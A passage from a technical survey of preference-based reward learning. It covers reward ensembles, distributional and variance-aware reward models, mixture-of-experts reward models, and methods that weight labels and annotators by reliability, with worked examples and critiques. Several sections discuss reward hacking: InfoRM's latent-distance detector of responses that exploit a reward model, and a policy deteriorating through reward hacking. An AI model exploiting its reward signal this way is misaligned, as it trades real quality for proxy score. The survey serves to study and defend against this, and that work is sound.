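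Because the weights vary between states, the choice of zero point for each member's rewards also matters. Adding 1 to every reward from the second member raises the combined reward by 0.84 in the state above, but by only 0.04 in a state where that member's weight is 0.04. An arbitrary constant can therefore change which behaviour the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues normalised each member's rewards before averaging, a step that Xue and colleagues don't mention. The effect is small if the members have similar average rewards.

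### Does distance mean confidence?

The argument for the weights is reasonable for inputs like those in the training data. On those inputs, the penalty pushes the encoder towards the standard normal unless the latent vector helps to predict the labels, so a large divergence means that the latent vector is helping the member predict them. But a member that has memorised mistaken labels also needs an informative latent vector, so the rule could give it more weight than a member that has ignored them.

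The argument is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, because the penalty was never applied to them and a neural network has no general tendency to output the standard normal there. Suppose two members' encoders each have one latent dimension with a standard deviation of 1, and their means grow in proportion to the robot's speed. At an ordinary speed, the means are 1 and 0.5, the divergences are 0.5 and 0.125, and the weights are 59% and 41%. At four times that speed, the means are 4 and 2 and the divergences are 8 and 2, so the first member gets 99.8% of the weight. It gets more weight because its mean grows faster with speed, even though it has no more data about such speeds than the second.

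The language reward model InfoRM gives another reason for doubt, because responses that exploit it lie far from ordinary ones in its latent space. Miao and colleagues did not reliably see this in reward models without InfoRM's bottleneck. In a follow-up paper, they tested the finding on four language models and 15 datasets. They measured each response's Mahalanobis distance from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. This measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between dimensions. If those earlier responses follow a Gaussian, the squared distance has a known distribution, so each response gets a p-value. They flag responses with p-values below a threshold such as 0.01 and use the flagged share to measure reward hacking.

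Xue and colleagues treat distance as a sign of knowledge, while Miao and colleagues treat it as a sign of exploitation. They measure distance from different points, so their claims don't strictly contradict each other. Suppose an encoder has one latent dimension with a standard deviation of 1, and its means for ordinary responses centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Latent mean of a response | Divergence from the standard normal | Distance from ordinary responses |
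|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 standard deviations |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6 standard deviations |

Under both interpretations, the response at 0 calls for caution and the response at 2 is acceptable. The interpretations conflict over the response at 5, which has the largest divergence and is the most extreme outlier. This conflict matters most in practice because a policy that exploits the reward model tends to produce extreme inputs. A strong constraint makes the conflict worse by moving ordinary inputs towards the standard normal, so that the two reference points nearly coincide.

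The confidence weights give the most influence to the member that places the input furthest out. This does not directly raise an outlier's reward, because the weights compare members on the same input, and the member with the most weight may give a low reward. Miao and colleagues instead penalize distance, which they show is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the latent space. Xue and colleagues' ablation shows that their weights helped on one task, but not why. One could test the premise by checking on held-out comparisons, including some from late in training, whether members predict the true preference more accurately when their divergence is larger.

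### Agreement on a tie

Disagreement between reward models is different from disagreement between people. Suppose annotators split evenly between $A$ and $B$, and each member of an ensemble learns from its own random sample of their labels. With 16 labels per member, the fitted difference in reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the members often disagree about which option is better. With 1,600 labels per member, it is about 0.05, and the members agree that the options are tied, even though the annotators are as divided as before.

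The members' agreement accurately reflects the pooled labels. But because they agree, a worst-case or uncertainty-penalised rule barely lowers the reward, even if half of the annotators strongly object to whichever option the policy chooses. To represent this conflict between annotators, the model has to output more than one number per response.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for this problem, gives each response a probability distribution over utilities. The spread is meant to represent differences between people or labelling criteria, so it should remain even with unlimited data. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss for a label that prefers $a$ to $b$ is

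$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced utilities, ten in the language-model experiments. The predicted preference is then the chance that a draw for $a$ exceeds a draw for $b$, counting ties as half.

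The model can learn the spread without data on who gave which label, because comparisons involving a divisive response are less predictable. If $a$ leads $b$ by 2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, $a$ should win 99.8% of the time. If $a$'s standard deviation is 3, that falls to 74%. A response therefore gets a large spread if it beats weak alternatives, and loses to strong ones, only slightly more than half the time.

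This assumes that the utilities of the two responses are independent, which is often wrong when one person judges both. Suppose annotators disagree about how good long answers are, but all agree on which of two long answers is better. If the model gives the two answers means of 1.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 2, it predicts that only 57% of people will prefer the first. Its estimates are then a compromise between fitting the comparisons on which people agree and fitting those on which they don't.

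Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the spread across a dataset with

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. On their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, $r^2$ was 0.53 for the mean-and-variance version, compared with 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone. The other version showed the same pattern. The models had picked up the mixture of criteria without being told about it.

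Ranking responses by a low quantile of their distributions, instead of the mean, takes the spread into account. For a Gaussian, the 1% quantile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. A harmful answer with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.8 scores −0.86, so it ranks below a refusal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, which scores −0.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this method on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer. The models below all learned from the mixed labels.

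| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utility levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten utility levels, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the low quantile. With responses ranked by the mean, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. The best version reduced failures from 47 to 25, though the test was small. The experiment only measured how reward models rank fixed responses, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on the quantile would behave.

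Choosing a low quantile also means deciding whose objections count. A low quantile makes sense for dangerous answers, where a strong objection on one criterion should outweigh moderate approval on another. On matters of taste, it favours bland responses that nobody dislikes much over responses that many people love and some dislike.

### Anchoring the mean and the variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons can't fully determine a mean and a standard deviation. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for ordinary rewards, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves the loss unchanged. They remove this freedom by adding two labels for each individual response, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. The model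 predicts the chance of exceeding each threshold as

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

Two known probabilities are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation. With thresholds at −1 and 1, suppose a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 50% chance of exceeding the higher one. The 50% chance puts the mean at 1. The 84% chance puts the lower threshold one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. Training combines the loss on these anchor labels with the loss on the comparisons, where each comparison's label is the fraction of annotators who preferred the first response.

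Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored each response with either an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. They then trained reward models on four datasets with several labels per comparison and measured the models' accuracy on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. The results below are for reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model.

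| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian without anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The anchors helped a great deal on RewardBench and much less on PPE-P, where the plain Bradley–Terry model was more accurate after training on MultiPref. Without anchors, the Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley–Terry. Fang and colleagues found that the Gaussian model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and that anchors weakened the correlation.

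They then trained a policy with the reward models trained on MultiPref, and scored its responses to 500 held-out prompts with a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The anchored models stayed stable throughout training, while the Gaussian model without anchors soon deteriorated through reward hacking. When the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, ranking by lower quantiles gave better results, which is consistent with the jailbreak experiment.

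These gains may come more from the extra labels than from solving the mathematical problem. Adding a constant to every mean, or rescaling the means and standard deviations together, doesn't change how responses rank by mean or by quantile, so a model that picks the best of several responses doesn't need a fixed offset or scale. But the anchors add a strong model's judgements of individual responses, which the other methods in the comparison didn't receive. A fairer test would give a Bradley–Terry model the same scores as additional training data. The anchors also contain no information about how people disagree, since each response gets its labels from one automatic score. Labels from several people per response would serve the original purpose better but cost more.

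### Specialised members in PrefMoE

*PrefMoE* keeps a single reward but divides the work of predicting it between specialised parts of one network. This is a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a sub-network and a router sets how much each one counts. Shared layers first process a segment's states and actions separately. Each of four experts then combines the two in its own way and outputs a reward for every step. The router reads a summary of the whole segment $A$ and outputs weights $g_k(A)$ that add up to 1. The reward for step $t$ and the total for the segment are

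$$\hat r_t(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(A)\, \hat r_t^{\,k}(A), \qquad R(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(A)\, R_k(A).$$

All experts train together on the usual loss, so unlike the members of an ensemble, they are not independent estimates of the same reward. A small penalty keeps the experts' average weights close to equal. Without it, the router came to rely on one expert within the first 1,000 of 10,000 passes through the data.

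The router's input includes the segment but not the annotator's identity. The model therefore assigns a clip the same reward for two people with opposite tastes, and if annotators split evenly between two clips, the clips still tie. The network can apply different criteria to different kinds of movement, such as stability to one and forward progress to another, but not to the same movement for different people. The total $R(A)$ is still one number per segment, so with unlimited labels and enough flexibility it would rank segments by Borda count, like any other shared reward.

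The evidence for *PrefMoE* comes from human labels, so it is more informative about real crowds than Xue and colleagues' simulation. A crowd of 100 annotators labelled segments for six locomotion tasks and two mazes, and ten annotators labelled five robot-arm tasks. The policies learned from fixed datasets of behaviour, so the test does not cover the training loop where new behaviour leads to new labels. The table gives averages over five runs. Locomotion and maze scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert one 100, and robot-arm scores are percentage success rates.

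| Reward model | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7 |
| RIME-offline, which filters suspicious labels | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5 |
| PrefMMT, the same network with one expert | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| PrefMoE, with four experts | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement over the step-by-step model comes from processing whole segments, which PrefMMT also does. The experts add 6.9 points on locomotion, 6.4 on the mazes and 1.2 on the robot arm. The gain varies a lot by task. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, a locomotion dataset of mixed quality, the score rose from 47.0 to 56.3. On a Walker2d dataset that included expert behaviour, it rose only from 107.2 to 108.4. The score fell from 80.8 to 74.7 for opening a door, and the step-by-step model did best for closing a window, at 75.4.

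*PrefMoE* attributes these differences to how much annotators disagree about a task. When judging door opening, for example, annotators may all look for the same moment of contact, which leaves the experts nothing to specialise in. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure disagreement for each task. The paper also applies it to the medium-sized maze, where its text reports a narrow loss to PrefMMT but its table reports a win, 65.1 to 60.4.

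Another test randomly flipped some of the locomotion labels, which already contained mistakes. For each 10% of labels flipped, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points, PrefMMT 6.8 and RIME-offline 2.5. With 30% flipped, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and was still well ahead, while RIME-offline had overtaken PrefMMT by 59.8 to 57.0. The experts therefore also helped against random errors, even though such errors don't reflect a different set of values that an expert could learn.

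The last test varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 with the number of comparisons fixed. As annotators were added, PrefMoE's score hardly changed while PrefMMT's fell sharply, so the gap between them grew from negligible to substantial. *PrefMoE* interprets this as experts absorbing new preferences. Since the router isn't given the annotator's identity, the experts may instead be limiting how much contradictory labels disturb the shared parts of the network. The result could also come from four experts having more parameters than one, since the experiments don't include a single expert of the same total size. Comparing the experts' predictions with individual annotators' labels would show whether any expert had learned a particular group's preferences.

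## Weighting labels and annotators by reliability

Averaging several reward models doesn't remove errors that come from the labels they share. Reliability methods try to identify which labels or annotators should have less influence. Some use only the labels, without a record of who gave them.

### Filtering, flipping and robust losses

The reward model can be used to check its own labels. If it gives $A$ a 95% chance and the label favours $B$, the label has a loss of 3.0, which makes it suspect. The training program can drop such labels or, if the conflict is strong enough, flip them. *RIME* (2024) adds this filtering and flipping to PEBBLE, with a warm start for the reward model between the exploration phase and the first labels. A reasonable starting point matters because the filter compares new labels with the predictions of a model trained on old ones. If that model already overrates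 lunging, the labels that could correct it have the highest losses, and the filter removes them first.

Filtering also changes the result when annotators persistently disagree. If 60% of labels favour a fast walk and 40% a smooth one, the usual loss gives the fast walk a reward 0.41 higher. If a filter then drops every label with a predicted probability below one half, it removes the entire 40%. The remaining labels are unanimous, so further training widens the gap.

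Robust losses keep every label but change its effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that labels flip at random and design a loss that cancels the resulting bias on average. A standard correction of this kind, for a flip rate $\varepsilon$, combines the loss for the recorded label $y$ with the loss for the opposite label $y'$:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y')}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

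In the first worked example, a label for $A$ had a loss of 0.37 and a label for $B$ a loss of 1.17. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corrected losses are 0.27 and 1.27. If the annotator really prefers $A$, nine labels out of ten favour $A$, so the average is $0.9 \times 0.27 + 0.1 \times 1.27 = 0.37$, which is the loss without any flips.

The correction turns a share $p$ of labels for $A$ into $(p - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a share of 90% becomes 94%, and the fitted lead rises from 2.20 to 2.83. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random gives the same lead. But when $A$ correctly leads by 8, a mistaken label has almost no effect under their assumption, while under this correction its loss has a slope of 1.06, slightly steeper than the ordinary loss. The correction works only on average over many labels.

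Chowdhury and colleagues found their method more robust than ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) on two language tasks. *CompassDPO* (2026) later tested it by flipping up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Their correction slowed the decline in performance, but the drop was still noticeable at higher flip rates. *CompassDPO* suggests that applying the same correction to every label isn't enough when wrong labels distort individual training updates.

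Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. One way to do this is to give each comparison its own correction $\delta$, which shifts the reward difference towards the recorded answer. A penalty $\lambda|\delta|$ keeps most corrections at exactly zero. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the correction stays at zero if the model already gives the label at least a 30% chance. For a less likely label, the correction raises that probability to 30%, which limits the size of the label's gradient with respect to the reward difference to 0.7.

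Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method finds the true reward if, among other conditions, the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. The share of wrong labels must therefore shrink towards zero as the data grow. This condition rules out a crowd that errs on a steady 10% of comparisons or one with a 40% minority. The method still made learned rewards more robust to several kinds of corrupted labels in experiments on robot control and text generation.

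### Curating labels for language models

Developers of language reward models already filter and flip labels on a large scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People checked a small part under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it. Language models labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. The last stage was fully automatic, and one of its filters kept a pair if its original label agreed both with a reward model trained only on human-checked data and with either the language-model judges or the best current reward model.

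The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. A version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6%, so many of the discarded labels seem to have been informative but backwards. In an earlier version of the dataset, training on an additional 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model.

In one experiment, a round of human label checking raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they used the full protocol. Some bad labels thus come from capable people who lack the information or tools to judge well. Providing these can correct labels that a filter could only discard.

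These benchmarks mainly test whether a model picks the response marked as better. The pipeline may also have removed labels that reflected a legitimate minority taste, since those labels would conflict with the reward models too, but the benchmarks can't show whether it did.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can estimate how accurate each annotator is. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It assumes that every question has a true answer, that each annotator has fixed error rates, and that annotators make their errors independently.

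If the error rates are known, Bayes' rule combines the labels. Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers $A$ and two annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 prefer $B$. With even prior odds,

$$\frac{P(A \text{ is right})}{P(B \text{ is right})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 4.$$

$A$ is therefore right with probability 0.8, although the majority chose $B$. In effect, each label has a weight of $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9, 0.41 at 0.6 and zero at 0.5. At an accuracy of 0.1, it is −2.20, so the label counts as strong evidence for the opposite answer.

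Nobody knows these accuracies in advance, but they can be estimated from how often annotators agree. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $a_{12}$ is their rate of agreement, then

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2q_1 - 1)(2q_2 - 1).$$

In the example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. So the left-hand side is 0.16 for the pairs that include the best annotator and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Therefore $(2q_1 - 1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, and $q_1$ is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, the other two accuracies are 0.4 instead of 0.6.

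Both solutions fit the agreement rates equally well. Choosing between them requires an extra assumption, usually that annotators are right more often than wrong. The same ambiguity arises in the methods that learn a reward function.

Dawid and Skene's method treats each question separately, so a pair with only one label reveals nothing about the annotator's accuracy. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, links the pairs through a score for each item. With $d$ for the difference in score between $A$ and $B$, Hosseini and colleagues give its formula as

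$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(d) + (1 - q_k)\,\sigma(-d),$$

where $q_k$ is the chance that annotator $k$ reports the answer that the Bradley–Terry model generates. At a difference of 0.8, an annotator with $q_k = 0.9$ picks $A$ 65% of the time and one with $q_k = 0.1$ picks it 35% of the time. Setting $q_k = 0.95$ for everyone gives $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$, which is the formula of Christiano and colleagues. Crowd-BT in effect replaces their fixed error rate with one that it learns for each person.

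Later crowdsourcing methods, such as GLAD and MACE, refine these estimates. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes this line of work as modelling annotators' competence together with item difficulty and label uncertainty. Difficulty matters because an annotator who is given the hardest pairs would otherwise look careless.

*RE-PO* (2025) applies the Crowd-BT formula to language models. For each label, it computes the probability $w$ that the label is correct, given the model's prediction $p$ for the recorded answer and the annotator's reliability $\eta$:

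$$w = \frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p + (1 - \eta)(1 - p)}.$$

Suppose the model gives the recorded answer a 20% chance. The probability $w$ that the label is correct is then 0.69 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only 0.27 if it is 0.6. Training uses $w$ as a soft label, giving the recorded answer weight $w$ and the opposite answer weight $1 - w$. The annotator's new reliability is the average of $w$ over all their labels. This method gives more weight to a surprising label when it comes from someone who is usually right, unlike a filter that ignores who gave the label.

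According to Hosseini and colleagues, reliability-aware preference learning (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) estimates how reliable each judgement is and weights the reward model's training accordingly. It doesn't assign a fixed weight to each person.

### Weighting comparisons by agreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines Dawid and Skene's method with a weight for each comparison. Its method, RGPO, assumes that each comparison $i$ has a hidden true preference $t$, which is the first response, the second response or a tie. It estimates the probability $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ that annotator $j$ gives label $k$ when the true preference is $t$. These probabilities can represent an annotator who reports ties too often, which a single accuracy score per annotator can't.

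RGPO starts with an initial estimate of these probabilities and computes how likely each true preference is, given the labels $y_{ij}$ that annotators gave:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of all comparisons with true preference $t$. RGPO then sets $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ to the proportion of annotator $j$'s labels that were $k$ when the true preference was $t$, weighting each comparison by $\gamma_{it}$, and updates $\pi_t$ to the average of $\gamma_{it}$. It alternates between recomputing $\gamma_{it}$ and making these updates until the estimates settle, though not necessarily at the best possible solution. An annotator's reliability is the average probability of a correct label across the three possible preferences, so random guessing scores one third.

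RGPO drops comparisons where a tie is most likely and trains on the most likely preference in the rest. It weights each of these by how strongly the annotators agree. Leaving out labels that report a tie, let $P$ be the share of the annotators' total reliability on one side and $H(P)$ its entropy in bits, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The agreement score is $s = 1 - H(P)$, and the weight is

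$$\tilde s = \frac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right).$$

The score $s$ is never negative and $\tanh(0) = 0$, so the weight can't fall below one half. The table uses the default $\lambda = 1$ and annotators of equal reliability.

| Votes | Agreement score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A unanimous comparison counts only 1.76 times as much as an evenly split one, and no value of $\lambda$ can raise this ratio above 2. Yet Huang and colleagues describe the weight of contested comparisons as minimal. An appendix mentions normalising the weights to the range from 0 to 1. If this means stretching them across the whole range, the lowest weight would become 0.

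The weight also uses reliability differently from the estimation step. When one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers $A$ and two with 0.6 prefer $B$, Bayes' rule favours $A$ by 4 to 1. But the weight formula adds up the accuracies themselves, so $A$ gets 43% of the total and $B$ gets 57%, which is nearly an even split.

Huang and colleagues trained language models on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 annotators, and on the HelpSteer2 pairs. They added RGPO to DPO and to two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO. The benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's responses beat those of a GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures below correct for response length. Before this training, the Llama-3-8B model in the table scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.9% on Arena-Hard.

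| Data and method | AlpacaEval 2 | With RGPO | Arena-Hard | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 41.8% |

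RGPO improved every score in the table, mostly by one to three points. The largest gains were with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary SimPO had failed, although the Arena-Hard score there remained below the model's score before training. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also improved on AlpacaEval 2 in every case. On Arena-Hard, it lost about a point with DPO and half a point with IPO when trained on MultiPref.

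Further tests with Llama-3-8B and DPO on MultiPref suggest that the choice of training pairs matters more than the weights. Removing the agreement weights lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.3% to 37.5%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 35.8%, about the same as ordinary DPO. Using $s$ itself as the weight, which does fall to zero for an even split, gave 35.5%. That score may be low partly because these weights are small overall, which weakens training.

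It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO dropped 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, while a plain vote dropped 12%, and removing close calls might help even without reliability estimates. Huang and colleagues tried a simpler filter that removed labels their annotators had marked as uncertain. It reached only 36.1%, but it removed just 4% of labels. A better control would drop as many comparisons as RGPO did, starting with those where the vote was closest. RGPO also reduced training time by 19%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to less noise and better weighting, but it also trained on 19% fewer pairs.

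The HelpSteer2 results are even harder to attribute to knowledge of individual annotators, because the dataset doesn't record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues used a label's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity, so "annotator 3" may be many different people. They did find systematic differences between positions, including in average scores.

### Signed trust in TriTrust-PBRL

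Hosseini and colleagues put reliability weights inside the robot training loop. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, adds a trust parameter $\alpha_k$ for each annotator to the usual formula and learns it together with the shared reward:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\alpha_k\,(R(A) - R(B))\right).$$

The model takes an annotator's labels as given if their trust is positive, ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. With positive trust, the model also expects mistakes to become rare as one option's lead over the other grows. If $A$ leads by 8, an annotator with a trust of 0.5 should pick $A$ 98% of the time. Under Crowd-BT, an annotator with $q_k = 0.9$ would pick $A$ only 90% of the time, and a larger lead would not raise that rate.

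Training adjusts trust by how well the labels fit the current rewards. With $d$ for the difference in reward and $y$ equal to 1 for a label that favours $A$ and 0 for one that favours $B$, the slope of the loss with respect to trust is

$$\left[\sigma(\alpha_k d) - y\right] d.$$

At $d = 2$ and $\alpha_k = 0.5$, the slope is −0.54 for a label that favours $A$, which raises trust, and 1.46 for a label that favours $B$, which lowers it. If an annotator answers at random, the slope averages 0.46, which moves trust back towards zero. If an annotator keeps choosing the lower-reward segment, trust falls below zero. Each pair needs only one label, because the method compares annotators with the shared reward function rather than directly with one another.

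The working version limits each annotator's trust with a hyperbolic tangent, then divides it by the largest absolute value in the group, so that the largest trust becomes 1 or −1. It also weights each annotator's part of the reward loss in proportion to the absolute value of their trust. An annotator with a trust of 0.2 therefore has about one twenty-fifth of the influence of an annotator with a trust of 1, instead of the one fifth they would have without this weight.

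Reversing the sign of every reward and every annotator's trust leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. So we can't tell from the labels alone whether the majority is right and one annotator is adversarial, or the reverse. A policy trained on the reversed rewards, however, would learn the opposite of the intended behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues prove that when annotators' comparisons overlap enough, normalising trust leaves only this sign and an additive constant undetermined. The proof doesn't cover their robot experiments, where no two annotators label the same pair.

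The starting point of training determines the sign of the learned rewards. If all rewards start at zero and all annotators have equal trust, the first update fits the pooled labels as usual, so the larger group determines the sign. If the initial rewards are large and random, the trust values can instead adapt to a ranking that no annotator supports. Hosseini and colleagues tested both starts on synthetic data with 200 random seeds and counted a run as successful if its rewards correlated above 0.5 with the true rewards.

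| Annotators | Zero start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

They also tested every possible mix of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the right reward in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. With equal numbers of each, it did about as well as chance, and with more adversarial than reliable annotators, it learned the reversed reward. Random annotators had little effect except near a tie. A "reliable majority" therefore means that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones, even if they make up less than half of the group.

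Hosseini and colleagues attribute the poor results from a large random start to its arbitrary direction. But a start in an arbitrary direction should succeed in about half of all runs, so this doesn't fully explain the 18% success rate. Moderate random starts did much better, succeeding in at least 92% of runs in the mixtures with a reliable majority.

For the robot tasks, Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust-PBRL to PEBBLE and simulated three reliable annotators and an adversarial one. On Sweep Into, the resulting agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, and ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. On Cheetah-run, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of the other methods that learned from labels. The gaps were smaller when the fourth annotator answered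 at random. RIME was at a disadvantage with the adversarial annotator because, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, it wasn't designed for someone who reverses every preference.

On Walker-walk, an adversarial annotator was often more useful than a random one. With two reliable and three random annotators, the method scored 263 with 500 comparisons. Replacing one random annotator with an adversarial one raised the score to 533, because the method could reverse the adversarial annotator's labels. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

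Hosseini and colleagues also compared signed trust with what they call a Dawid–Skene baseline, which uses the Crowd-BT formula with the same reward network. The task was again Walker-walk, with two reliable annotators, two random and one adversarial. After 200,000 steps, the baseline scored about 400 and TriTrust-PBRL more than 800. The baseline later levelled off at about 850 and then dropped to about 700, while TriTrust-PBRL held at about 950.

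This result comes from one task and one mix of annotators. The simulated annotators also follow the formula that TriTrust-PBRL assumes, choosing according to $\sigma(\beta d)$ with $\beta$ equal to 1, 0 or −1. Annotators who err at a constant rate, for example because they sometimes press the wrong key, would fit the Crowd-BT formula better. A test with both kinds of error would show how much of the advantage depends on the annotators matching TriTrust-PBRL's formula.

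### Minorities treated as unreliable

In this model, a person with opposite values is indistinguishable from an adversary, no matter how many labels each provides. Someone whose true reward is the negative of the majority's prefers $A$ with probability $\sigma(-d)$. Someone who shares the majority's goal but lies about every preference reports $A$ with the same probability. TriTrust-PBRL reverses the labels from both.

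Suppose six annotators want a fast walk, four want a smooth one, and the smoother walk is always slower. With pooled labels, the four at least limit the fast walk's lead to 0.41. With negative trust, their labels count in favour of speed, as if all ten annotators wanted it, so the four would lose nothing by refusing to take part.

This can happen even when a minority agrees with the majority on some pairs. In the five-person case, the two people who rank $B$ over $C$ over $A$ agree with the majority on only one of the three pairs. An algorithm that took the majority's answers as the truth would estimate their accuracy at one third, which gives a weight of $\log(0.5) = -0.69$. This negative weight would make their labels count in reverse rather than just count for less, and $A$ would overtake $B$.

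In real datasets, a low reliability score may therefore reflect unusual taste. Huang and colleagues estimated reliability on MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues had found that differing tastes, especially about length, caused much of the disagreement. An annotator who consistently likes short answers in a group that likes long ones gets a low score. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden true preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but RGPO's reliability score still measures how often each annotator matches it.

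Shared mistakes cause a similar problem because they violate the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If most annotators remember only the end of a clip, the few who judge the whole clip will often disagree with them and appear unreliable.

The objection is weaker when annotators share a goal. If their job is to judge whether a robot has opened a door, someone who keeps preferring failed attempts is confused or malicious, and reversing their labels is reasonable. The robot experiments by Hosseini and colleagues cover this situation, since they score every policy by one true reward, but they don't test what happens to people who want something else.

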